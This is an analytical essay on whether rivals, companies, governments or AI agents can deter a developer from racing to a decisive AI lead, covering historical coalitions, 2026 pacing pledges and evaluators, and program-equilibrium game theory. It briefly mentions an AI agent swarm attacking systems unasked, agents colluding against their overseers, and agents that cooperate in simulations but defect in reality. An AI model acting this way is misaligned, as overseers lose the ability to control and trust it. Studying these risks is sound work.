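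By early December the League was about to consider an oil embargo, and reports reached London that Italy would treat one as an act of war. The British foreign secretary, Samuel Hoare, went to Paris and agreed a compromise with Pierre Laval, his French counterpart. Italy would receive part of the province of Tigre, which it had occupied, and strips of desert elsewhere. Ethiopia would get a port at Assab and a corridor to it. A large area in the south would remain Ethiopian in name, but Italians could settle and develop it, and Italian officials would have the largest role in running it. The French press published the plan, the British public was outraged, and Hoare resigned.

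Hansard (1935), the record of Parliament, contains Hoare's defence. He believed that an oil embargo might end the war if countries outside the League joined in. But he feared that Italy would respond by attacking only Britain, and that the League would break up if the other members didn't come to Britain's aid. Britain had sent ships to the Mediterranean and troops to Egypt, Malta and Aden. Hoare said the other members had moved "not a ship, not a machine, not a man". France was afraid of breaking with Italy because it hoped for Italian support against Germany.

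Hoare was defending his own conduct, but his account fits the theory well. Italy's threat put most of the risk of acting on whichever member did the most, so the other members had a reason to do less than Britain, and Britain had a reason to stop. A first mover in AI could do the same by announcing that it would retaliate only against the first rival to interfere. Like Qin's neighbours, France also had a second enemy to think about.

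Firmer sanctions might not have been enough either. *1935 sanctions against Italy* concludes from data on coal consumption that Italian industry would have survived a League embargo. Closing the Suez Canal would have hurt Italy more but carried a much greater risk of war. Italian troops took Addis Ababa in May 1936, and the League lifted its sanctions in July.

Farrell (2025) treats the British and French response as a failure of collective action. But the stakes for Britain and France were also fairly low. Italy could not have dominated them by conquering Ethiopia, whereas A would dominate all its rivals if it won. States might therefore try harder to stop A, but they might also decide, as in 1938, that it was not yet time to act.

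### The coalition that defeated Napoleon

Napoleon's enemies eventually combined, but for many years they had left the fighting to others, as Qin's enemies had. Prussia stayed out of the war in 1805 while France defeated Austria and Russia, and it accepted Hanover, which belonged to the British king, as its reward. A year later Prussia fought France with little help and lost.

This changed after Napoleon lost most of his army in Russia in 1812. Prussia and then Austria changed sides in 1813, and the allies defeated him at Leipzig that October. In the Treaty of Chaumont of March 1814, Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia each promised to keep 150,000 men in the field and not to make a separate peace. Britain also promised the other three £5 million for that year's fighting. Napoleon abdicated in April. The treaty fixed each member's contribution, barred members from letting Napoleon buy them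 off, and had Britain, the richest member, pay part of the others' costs.

The European powers responded quickly when Napoleon escaped from exile and landed in France on 1 March 1815. They were already meeting in Vienna, and declared him an outlaw on 13 March. On 25 March, Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia renewed their promise of 150,000 men each. The coalition defeated him at Waterloo on 18 June, less than four months after his landing. The League of Nations took longer than that to get its commission to Manchuria after Japan invaded.

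However, the 1815 coalition had armies already mobilised, an agreement to renew, and no doubts about its enemy's aims. These advantages came from more than twenty years of war with France, in which several earlier coalitions had failed. Rivals that failed once against a developer with a decisive strategic advantage would not get a second attempt.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) cites past alliances between enemies as grounds for hope, including Athens and Sparta against Persia, and the Western powers and the Soviet Union against Germany. MIRI thinks that a clear enough danger from superintelligence could likewise unite the United States and China. It doesn't expect the coalition to succeed by threats alone, because some powerful actors will believe they can win the race, so the coalition would have to make building superintelligence impossible. The examples are all coalitions that formed,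 so they don't show how often rivals failed to combine. The Soviet Union and the United States also didn't enter the war against Germany until 1941, too late to deter it. MIRI acknowledges the objection that the threat from AI isn't clear, and expects it to become clearer.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Experiments suggest that clarity about a danger can matter more than its size. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had 400 students play a game in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding.

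Players in some groups knew that the threshold was 150. Others knew only that it lay between 100 and 200, and a spin of a wheel set the exact number after they had bought their chips. The experiment also varied whether players knew the size of the loss or only that it would be between €10 and €20.

| What the players knew | Average number of chips per group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss | 151 | 8 of 10 groups avoided disaster |
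| Threshold only | 156 | 10 of 10 avoided it |
| Loss only | 77 | None avoided it |
| Neither | 80 | None avoided it |

Not knowing the size of the loss made no significant difference, but not knowing the threshold badly damaged cooperation. When players knew the threshold, 98 percent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When they knew only the loss, 82 percent bought fewer than they had pledged, and when they knew neither, 75 percent did. Many of these players had used their pledges to encourage others to buy chips.

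The players had good reason to behave this way. If the threshold is 150 and the others have bought 135, a player who buys 14 chips instead of 15 saves €0.95, net of the lost payment, but loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth only €0.15 to its buyer. Buying it pays only if the range is no wider than 15/0.95, or about 16 chips.

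Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested that prediction with 500 students:

| Possible threshold | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

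The six other groups in the second row still had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding disaster. When the range was only ten chips wider, every group suffered disaster.

A coalition that wants to stop A faces the same sort of uncertainty about how large a lead would be decisive. Suppose each of four rivals would lose 20 under A's rule, and can delay A by one month by giving up 3. If they all know that four months of delay are exactly enough, each month is worth 20 to the rival that provides it, as long as the others do their part. If the necessary delay is equally likely to be anything from zero to ten months, each month lowers A's chance of success by only ten percentage points. That is worth 2 to each rival, so none will give up 3 for it. Rivals would benefit from acting only if the range were narrower than about 6.7 months.

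Better intelligence might therefore do little to improve cooperation until it is quite precise. In the experiment, narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 did not save any group. Uncertainty about how badly A would treat its rivals should be less of an obstacle, unless many governments come to think that A would not harm them at all.

The students played once, for small sums, and could not punish one another. Real governments can punish one another and keep talking as the danger approaches. But chance set the threshold in the laboratory, whereas A could deliberately keep its rivals unsure where the threshold lies by hiding its best models and advancing in small steps. Even so, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups facing an uncertain threshold cooperate more than groups facing none.

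The rivals could instead choose a sharp line, such as a limit on computing power. Everyone would know what counts as a breach, but not whether a particular breach was dangerous, so a member could still tell itself that it was harmless and leave the response to others. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend penalizing those that stay out. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries that don't take part, so a country that expects most others to join does better by joining too. A coalition against A could similarly deny chips or market access to any member that failed to act, but its members would have to be willing to punish one another as well as A.

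## Whether rival companies can hold one another to a slowdown

During 2026, leading AI companies made several public statements about slowing down. To restrain one another, each would have to give up some speed, verify that its rivals had done the same, and have a way to punish any that cheated. So far the companies have made more progress on verification than on slowing down or punishing cheating.

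### The pledges

In June, Anthropic made the first offer, writing that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) sets out what Anthropic thought a credible pause would need. Well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to settle what starts the pause, what ends it and who rules on disputes. Anthropic expected that pausing alone would only hand the lead to another developer.

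OpenAI had taken a different position the day before, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. In *a blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI said that no single laboratory or company should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments should set the rules.

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities improve without halting development. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Another signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, valued the statement for creating common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate.

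Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September. He argued for slowing down because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and because a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries then agree on limits, and that governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September to admit evaluators too.

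On 29 September, representatives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that included a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

| Statement | Who is bound | To what | On what condition | Who checks | Stated penalty |
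|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Nobody yet | Slowing or pausing | Other frontier developers verifiably do so | Nobody yet | None |
| Employees, July | Nobody | Nothing, since it is a request to the US government | None | Nobody | None |
| Amodei, September | Anthropic | Admitting outside evaluators | None | The evaluators | None |
| Altman, September | OpenAI | Admitting outside evaluators | None | The evaluators | None |
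| White House accord, September | Six companies | Internal controls and audits | None | Each company's own auditors and board | None |
| Amodei, November | Anthropic, loosely | First steps towards the rules he wants in law | None | Partly the evaluators | None, unless Congress legislates |

The firm promises cover inspection and controls, and a company could keep them all while developing AI as fast as it liked. Only the June offer involved a company slowing down, and it was conditional. The employees' statement and Amodei's proposals for legislation endorse rules that someone else would have to make.

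A conditional offer can be sincere and still never take effect. Suppose company A will slow down whatever the others do, B will if one other company does, C if two do, D if three do and E if all four others do. A's decision then brings in B, which brings in C, and so on until all five have slowed down. But if A also waits for one other company to go first, none of them slows down, even though each would if the others did. Anthropic's June offer puts it close to the position of E, which waits for all the others.

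### What embedded evaluators can verify

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI company with access much like an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that such evaluators can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about it and speak directly to staff. Outside testers used to see little except finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) objects that a company may have been using a dangerous model internally long before that testing. A first mover would do its most important work during that period.

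Anthropic has since given six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture, and each company expects to spend at least $1 billion on evaluation capacity over five years. No standards exist yet for what evaluators may see, how they report or who pays them.

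METR's assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic gives an idea of what deep access can establish. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that between August and October METR saw test scores for unreleased models and internal training data, and interviewed researchers. In the public version of a report, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. METR learned that in the private version, which outsiders could not see, the company called it plausible that the factor was above two.

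Measuring the pace of progress proved much harder. METR estimated that the pace had roughly doubled, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. If the companies had agreed to a limit of 1.5 times the old pace, then on this evidence Anthropic might have been within the limit or moving at twice the limit. Rivals would have had no safe basis for punishing Anthropic. Evaluators could more easily check a concrete rule, such as a requirement that a person approve every large training run.

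Rivals also have to learn of a breach. Despite Anthropic's redactions, METR could publish its main conclusions and say which ones depended on evidence it had to leave out. A coalition might need only such conclusions, if all its members trusted the evaluator.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says plainly that it is not. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, and it has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to those companies' employees. Anthropic can also end the arrangement at any time.

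Gyges wrote this in September, before METR published its assessment. METR's account of the gap between the public and private reports suggests that it is willing to publish unwelcome findings. The point about revocable access is harder to answer, since a company planning to break its word could end the evaluators' access first. That would at least warn its rivals, but they would need to have decided beforehand how to respond.

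### A coalition without a punishment clause

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor checks the monitoring again, and an independent board committee oversees all three. Trump called the accord morally binding.

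All four layers operate inside a single company. The accord, as Mascellino describes it, gives Google no way to see OpenAI's audit and leaves open what the other five should do if one company ignores its auditor. League of Nations members had at least promised to cut off trade with an aggressor, even if they were then timid in choosing which goods to embargo. For A, the accord changes neither the chance that a dash succeeds nor the loss if it fails.

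Nvidia is the signatory best able to change that, because AI developers depend heavily on its chips. It could refuse to supply a company that broke the accord, but it never promised to, and it would lose the sales.

The accord may even have weakened an earlier promise by giving OpenAI an easier one to cite. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but finds that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access Altman had pledged. OpenAI said it was living up to the accord and did not mention the pledge.

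The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and left room for later laws. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. If the government shares Sacks's view, it may use the accord as a reason not to legislate.

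### What a company would lose by breaking its word

A company that broke a pledge might still lose staff. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) likes this but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic. The July statement shows that many employees want to be able to slow down, but its signatories did not promise to leave a company that refused. Losing them would also matter less to a developer whose AI systems already did most of the research.

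Customers may avoid a company with a bad safety record, but they also want the best model. A company that keeps to a slower pace could therefore lose more customers than one that cheats.

Liability applies only after someone has been harmed, so a company that raced without causing harm would owe nothing. Amodei wants companies to stay liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have followed every safety law. Mowshowitz agrees, but adds that liability isn't enough on its own.

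These penalties could deter ordinary cheating if evaluators made exposure likely. Suppose a company would gain 10 by secretly breaking a pledge and lose 15 in staff, customers and lawsuits if found out. It would cheat if the chance of exposure were 50 percent, because the expected loss would be only 7.5, but not if the chance were 80 percent, because the expected loss would be 12. The same penalty would do little to deter a bid for dominance. Adding 15 to A's loss from a failed dash raises the chance of success that A needs from 0.47 to only about 0.52.

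### The government as enforcer

The US government has stronger means of slowing a developer than rival companies do. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) recounts both episodes and concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

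So a government can stop a leading company from selling its products within days, without sabotage and without asking the company's rivals to share the burden. This makes it a capable enforcer, but not necessarily a reliable one. Taking a model off the market does not by itself stop the company from using it to build the next one, and a company trying to seize a decisive lead might not want to sell its best model.

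Deterrence also requires companies to know which actions would bring a response. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026), the government would not disclose how its arrangements for testing models work.

Companies may also doubt that the government would be impartial. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) explains that an appeals court upheld the designation in September, a month after another federal court found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. If a company expects to be punished for criticising the government, holding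 back its AI development protects it less, so it has less reason to value the status quo.

The government also wants American companies to stay ahead of China. If it discovered that A was about to gain a decisive lead, it might prefer to take over the project.

### Why a stronger agreement is difficult

American competition law forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually treat a deal among competitors to limit output as illegal whatever its purpose, and a joint pause looks very much like one. Felstead shows how the legal risk varies across the four versions of a pause in Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). In each, a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities:

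| Version | What holds companies to it | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Public pressure | Low |
| Companies agree to pause together | Their promises to one another | High |
| Each company signs a contract with the same auditor | The contracts | Lower, but still real |
| A law requires the pause | The government | Very low |

The features that would make a voluntary pause hold, such as verification and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement. Courts may not accept safety as a defence. The Supreme Court rejected that defence when an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding endangered the public. A court might treat catastrophic risks from AI differently, but companies would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out. Their lawyers could approve an accord without penalties much more easily.

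Investors are another obstacle. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors who buy at that valuation presumably expect fast growth, so a long slowdown would disappoint them. Altman said that OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could make confident safety decisions, but it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at the same time.

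Companies also point to China. Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. How much the American companies can slow down depends on their lead. If they are six months ahead and slow to half speed while Chinese companies keep their pace, the lead lasts a year. If they slow by only a quarter, it lasts two years. It would last longer if export controls slowed the Chinese companies, or if those companies relied on copying American models, since they would have less to copy. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

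Any limits written into law would need the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house of Congress to override his veto. Trump has resisted calls for new safety rules and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

### The bills before Congress

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three major proposals. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Anthropic had also circulated its own draft, which Politico published in October. The Next Web describes that draft in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026).

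| Proposal | Distinctive powers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Blocking dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before an advanced model's release | Approval applies to release, and a first mover may not release its model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions, and limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would take 18 months to start |
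| Anthropic's draft | Blocking a model through the courts | The government would have to show an imminent catastrophic risk |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to enforcing a slowdown, because it would let the government directly limit the speed of AI development. Government evaluators could also stay at a company without its permission. But if the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow 32-fold in 18 months.

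Anthropic's draft would have made the government wait until a danger was imminent before acting, which could be too late to stop a developer moving quickly toward a decisive lead. It would also have overridden some state laws, but the company then promised to rewrite that wording. In November Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed none of these proposals.

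### Whether anyone has slowed down

OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026). OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that its latest voluntary actions are first steps towards the legal limits he wants.

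Critics say the same companies are racing each other. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's attempt to lead by example, which it calls a "race to the top", also draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence. Amodei replies that "race to the top" does not mean building safe AI faster than others build unsafe AI, but he concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

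A delayed release is weak evidence of pacing, because research can continue on the unreleased model. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed is not strong evidence against pacing. METR stopped collecting evidence on 29 October, less than two months after Amodei's first essay, and a change of policy would take time to affect the trend.

Amodei warned that progress would still seem fast during a slowdown. If a company only doubled its pace of research when AI could have tripled it, it would have slowed down considerably, but outsiders would see only acceleration. Rivals could not distinguish it from a company going as fast as it could, unless they had agreed beforehand on a limit that evaluators could measure.

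## Whether AI agents could bind themselves to joint punishment

Companies and governments can always change their minds before they punish anyone, which makes their threats hard to believe. AI agents might avoid this problem because their developers could write the decision to punish into a program in advance and let other programs read it.

Take three agents, A, B and C, which each run a developer's AI project. B and C can punish A only by acting together:

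| What A does | What B and C do | A gets | B and C each get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Defects | Nothing | 8 | 1 |
| Defects | Punish A, at a cost of 1 each | 0 | 0 |

After A has defected, B and C each get 1 if they do nothing and 0 if they punish. They have nothing to gain by punishing, so A defects and keeps its 8. This is not the free-rider problem, since neither B nor C can leave the punishing to the other.

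### When the game goes on

Punishing can make sense if the agents will meet again. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than the worst payoff the others could force on it. Players are willing to punish because any player that refuses becomes the next target. That threat may not be enough if punishing hurts the punishers more than the target. Each player that refused would then need a longer punishment than the last, and even patient players give little weight to very distant losses. With three or more players, the proof therefore also gives the punishers slightly higher payoffs afterwards.

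Suppose the three agents play repeated rounds, and each round of punishment reduces the target's payoff by 3 and each punisher's by 1. If A gains 5 by defecting once, two rounds of punishment outweigh that gain because A loses 6. B could avoid losing 1 by staying out of a round, but it would then become the target and lose 6.

The scheme breaks down if A's first success may put it beyond punishment. Suppose the agents expect nine more rounds on average. With probability s, A's defection gives it lasting dominance, worth 8 in every later round. Otherwise the others punish it for the rest of the game. A defects if

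8 + 9 × 8s > 3 + 9 × 3,

which is true when s is above 31 percent. Greater patience hardly helps. Even with a thousand more rounds to come, the limit is just under 37.5 percent, because A would also have longer to enjoy its dominance. If success is certain to be permanent, the prospect of later rounds doesn't deter A at all.

The agents must also not know which round is the last. If they do, everyone defects in that round because no one can be punished afterward. Since everyone will defect in the last round anyway, the threat of defecting then can't deter anyone in the round before. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same reasoning rules out cooperation in every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin show that a small chance of facing a "crazy" player, one that punishes even when punishing leaves it worse off, can restore cooperation for most of a long game. An AI agent could be designed to be such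 a player.

### Programs that read one another

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies players who submit programs instead of choosing actions. A shared computer runs the programs, and each program can read the text of the others before it acts. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only their own program.

In the three-agent example, each developer could submit a program that holds back if all three programs are identical and, if one differs, punishes the agent that runs it. When all three submit it, each gets 3. If A's developer submits anything else, the programs of B and C detect the difference and A gets 0. B's developer also can't gain by leaving out the instruction to punish, because B's program would then differ and B would become the target. Punishing A would still reduce B's and C's payoffs by 1 each, but this happens only if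 the programs don't match, and nobody reconsiders after the programs have started.

These programs also react to A's code, whereas players in a repeated game react to what A has already done. B and C can therefore respond before A succeeds, so the method suits a game that would end the first time A succeeded.

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) extends the idea from programs to any device that commits a player conditionally, such as a lawyer, a contract or an advertisement. In one example, a divorcing couple can each hire a tough lawyer or a flexible one who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. Both do best to hire flexible lawyers, so they cooperate even though they will never face each other again. Two players with enough such devices to choose from can reach any outcome that gives each at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent, and they use the devices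 voluntarily. According to the paper, the same technique works with more than two players if the punishers can coordinate their actions.

That range of outcomes includes very unfair ones. If the three agents could divide their 9 units as they liked, a program that gave 7 to A and 1 to each of the others would be as stable as an equal split, because any agent that rejected it would get 0.

A program equilibrium also guarantees only that no player can gain by deviating alone. Suppose A pays B's developer 3 to submit a program that never punishes. A then defects, and C can't punish it without help. After the payment, A has 5 and B has 4, so both do better than they would by holding back. Tennenholtz's program for larger groups, which checks the players in order and punishes the first whose code differs, doesn't prevent this. But A has to make its offer before B's program starts running, because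 a bribe can't change what the program does after that.

### Matching without identical code

Programs that cooperate only when their code matches exactly can fail to cooperate because of trivial differences. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), a podcast interview, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld points out that one extra space is enough to break the match. So is writing "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" instead of "if they are the same, cooperate, otherwise defect". Developers who wrote their agents separately could therefore end up punishing one another over minor differences in code.

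*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies programs that search for proofs about what other programs will do. One of them defects unless it finds a proof, within a fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate. When it meets a copy of itself, each program has to prove that the other will find a proof about it, which seems circular. Critch and colleagues described this case to about 100 computer scientists, and around 95 percent guessed that the search would fail and both programs would defect.

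If two copies of a program each cooperate only when they can prove the other will, they both cooperate, provided they search long enough for a proof. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, then it can prove the statement. Here a proof that both programs will cooperate would make them cooperate, so a proof exists and both find it. By the same logic, if two copies of a program each cooperate unless they can prove the other will defect, they both defect, even though this rule sounds friendlier. A coalition would therefore do better with agents that require proof of restraint than with agents that assume restraint unless they can prove otherwise.

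Proofs of this kind work for short programs written in clear code. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) notes that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. Running the other program to see what it does is more practical, but if two programs each run the other before acting, neither ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this by having each program cooperate with a small probability without running the other, and otherwise simulate its opponent and copy what it does. If that probability is 5 percent, the chain of simulations ends after 19 steps on average.

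A third agent makes this much harder. If each program simulates two others, the number of simulations nearly doubles at every step and may never stop growing. A program could instead simulate just one of the others, chosen at random, but the result might be ambiguous. If A's program simulates B and B defects, B may have defected without provocation or may be punishing C for an earlier defection, so A can't tell which of them to punish.

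Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs a shared source of random numbers. Each program can then simulate the others at earlier and earlier stages of an imagined repeated game to find out which one defected first. Simulation can sustain nearly every outcome that exact matching can, though the range is narrower without shared randomness. The programs must also be unable to tell when they are in a simulation, because an AI agent that recognised one might cooperate in every simulation and defect in reality.

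### What real AI systems lack

Tennenholtz's programs are a few lines long, run on a shared computer and do not change after submission. None of this is true of a frontier AI model. Its behaviour depends on billions of weights, and nobody can tell from reading them whether it will carry out a punishment. A developer also has good reason not to show the weights to rivals, since anyone who copied them would have the model.

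Rivals may only be able to question the model or learn which family of models it belongs to. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) represent this by giving each program only partial information about its opponent. In their simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency led to more cooperation, so even a limited view could help. But Duclaux and colleagues regard this cooperation as a danger, because people may have AI agents check one another's work, and agents that know enough about one another could collude against the people they work for. Making agents readable to one another so that they can enforce restraint could therefore make them harder to supervise.

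An unreadable model could still act through a short, readable program. Language models can already write such programs and respond to one another's code, and *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) reports that groups of these models reach approximate program equilibria. For example, a short program could hold A's deposit and pay it to B and C if A broke the agreement. But the program could impose only penalties it controls, and it would need reliable evidence of the breach. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that cryptographic systems can support such commitments but introduce new security risks.

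Rivals also need to know that the model they inspected is the one in use. Tennenholtz's shared computer guarantees this, but A runs its models in its own data centres and could show B one model while using another. In the example, A would try this if it had more than a 37.5 percent chance of getting away with it, because 0.375 × 8 = 3. A facility that all three developers trusted to run their agents would solve the problem, provided they moved the agents there before any of them made a bid for dominance and made sure that nobody kept a second model elsewhere.

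Even an honest inspection becomes outdated, because developers keep training their models. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes that people might reprogram an agent's preferences. B's agent might be ready to punish A, but B's developer could retrain it or switch it off as soon as A defected, and so avoid losing 1 by punishing. The developer would then back out of the commitment just as it would have without an AI agent.

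### Agents that answer to an owner

If an owner can correct an AI agent at any time, the agent's commitment to joint punishment is only as firm as the owner's. Taking away the owner's power to intervene would fix this, but it would also remove the means of stopping an agent that had made a mistake or begun to pursue goals of its own. Many people want to restrain AI development because they fear losing control in this way.

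The developer could make the commitment instead, with a deposit like the one in the first example. If stopping its agent from punishing a defector would save B's developer 1 but make it forfeit 2, it lets the punishment go ahead. It can still intervene in an emergency, but it would also be slower to stop a mistaken punishment, because it would tolerate any harm to itself smaller than 2.

Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions can make themselves readable too, through their bylaws, staff and working practices. They imagine two organisations, each with a policy of cooperating once it knows the other will. They inspect each other, then both sign a statement predicting that they will cooperate. The statement is self-fulfilling, like the proof that two programs find about each other. But it is not a contract and adds no penalty for failing to cooperate, so it is only as reliable as the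 policies behind it.

A coalition that relies on owners' commitments therefore depends again on the law, contracts and reputation. AI agents could still help by watching for breaches and responding within minutes, which would shorten the delay between a warning and a joint decision. But the owners would have to authorise that response in advance, and companies that did so jointly could face the same competition-law risk as a joint pause.

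### Racing to commit first

If agents could bind themselves, each might want to do so before the others. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, as long as the other can still steer. Similarly, an agent that makes the best of whatever others have decided will give way to any firm commitment it learns about. A could announce that it will punish B and C unless they accept 1 each and leave 7 for A, and they would be better off agreeing than ending up with 0.

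This gives every agent a reason to commit early, before it has thought carefully or learned much about the others. If A and B each commit to taking 7 of the 9 units, they can't both succeed, and neither can back down. Even two agents that aren't greedy might end up in a fight neither wanted, if each commits to punishing bullying but they disagree slightly about what counts as a fair demand.

One defence is to make unfair demands unprofitable. If B and C think that A should get 3, they can accept its demand for 7 with a probability just under 3/7, or about 43 percent. A then gets slightly less than 3 on average, so it gains nothing by demanding 7. The defence works only if A learns of it before committing. If A has already committed to demanding 7, the agents fight in about 57 percent of cases.

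It is uncertain whether a more general solution exists. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that an agent could resist the pressure by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in that argument. The argument may still offer a way to stop a small conflict between two commitments from growing into a disaster.

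Commitments can also contradict one another without any race. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each promise to charge $50 less than the other, which no pair of prices can satisfy. They avoid such contradictions by having each commitment device respond to the other device, such as the text of a rival's advertisement, rather than to the resulting price. Commitments to punish raise the same problem. If B's agent punishes anyone that attacks another developer, and C's agent punishes anyone that fails to attack a defector, then after A defects, every other agent faces punishment whatever it does.

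An agent that can't reconsider will also carry out mistaken punishments. Suppose each of the three agents has a 5 percent chance of looking like a defector when it has done nothing wrong. On average, each loses 0.15 from being punished by mistake and 0.1 from helping to punish the other two, which leaves it with 2.75 instead of 3. That loss is reasonable in exchange for restraint. If each mistake instead started a conflict in which every agent lost 100, the expected loss for each agent would be about 15, far more than restraint is worth. Automatic punishment is therefore better suited to fines and lost access to chips than to attacks on data centres.

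### A superintelligence that punishes its makers

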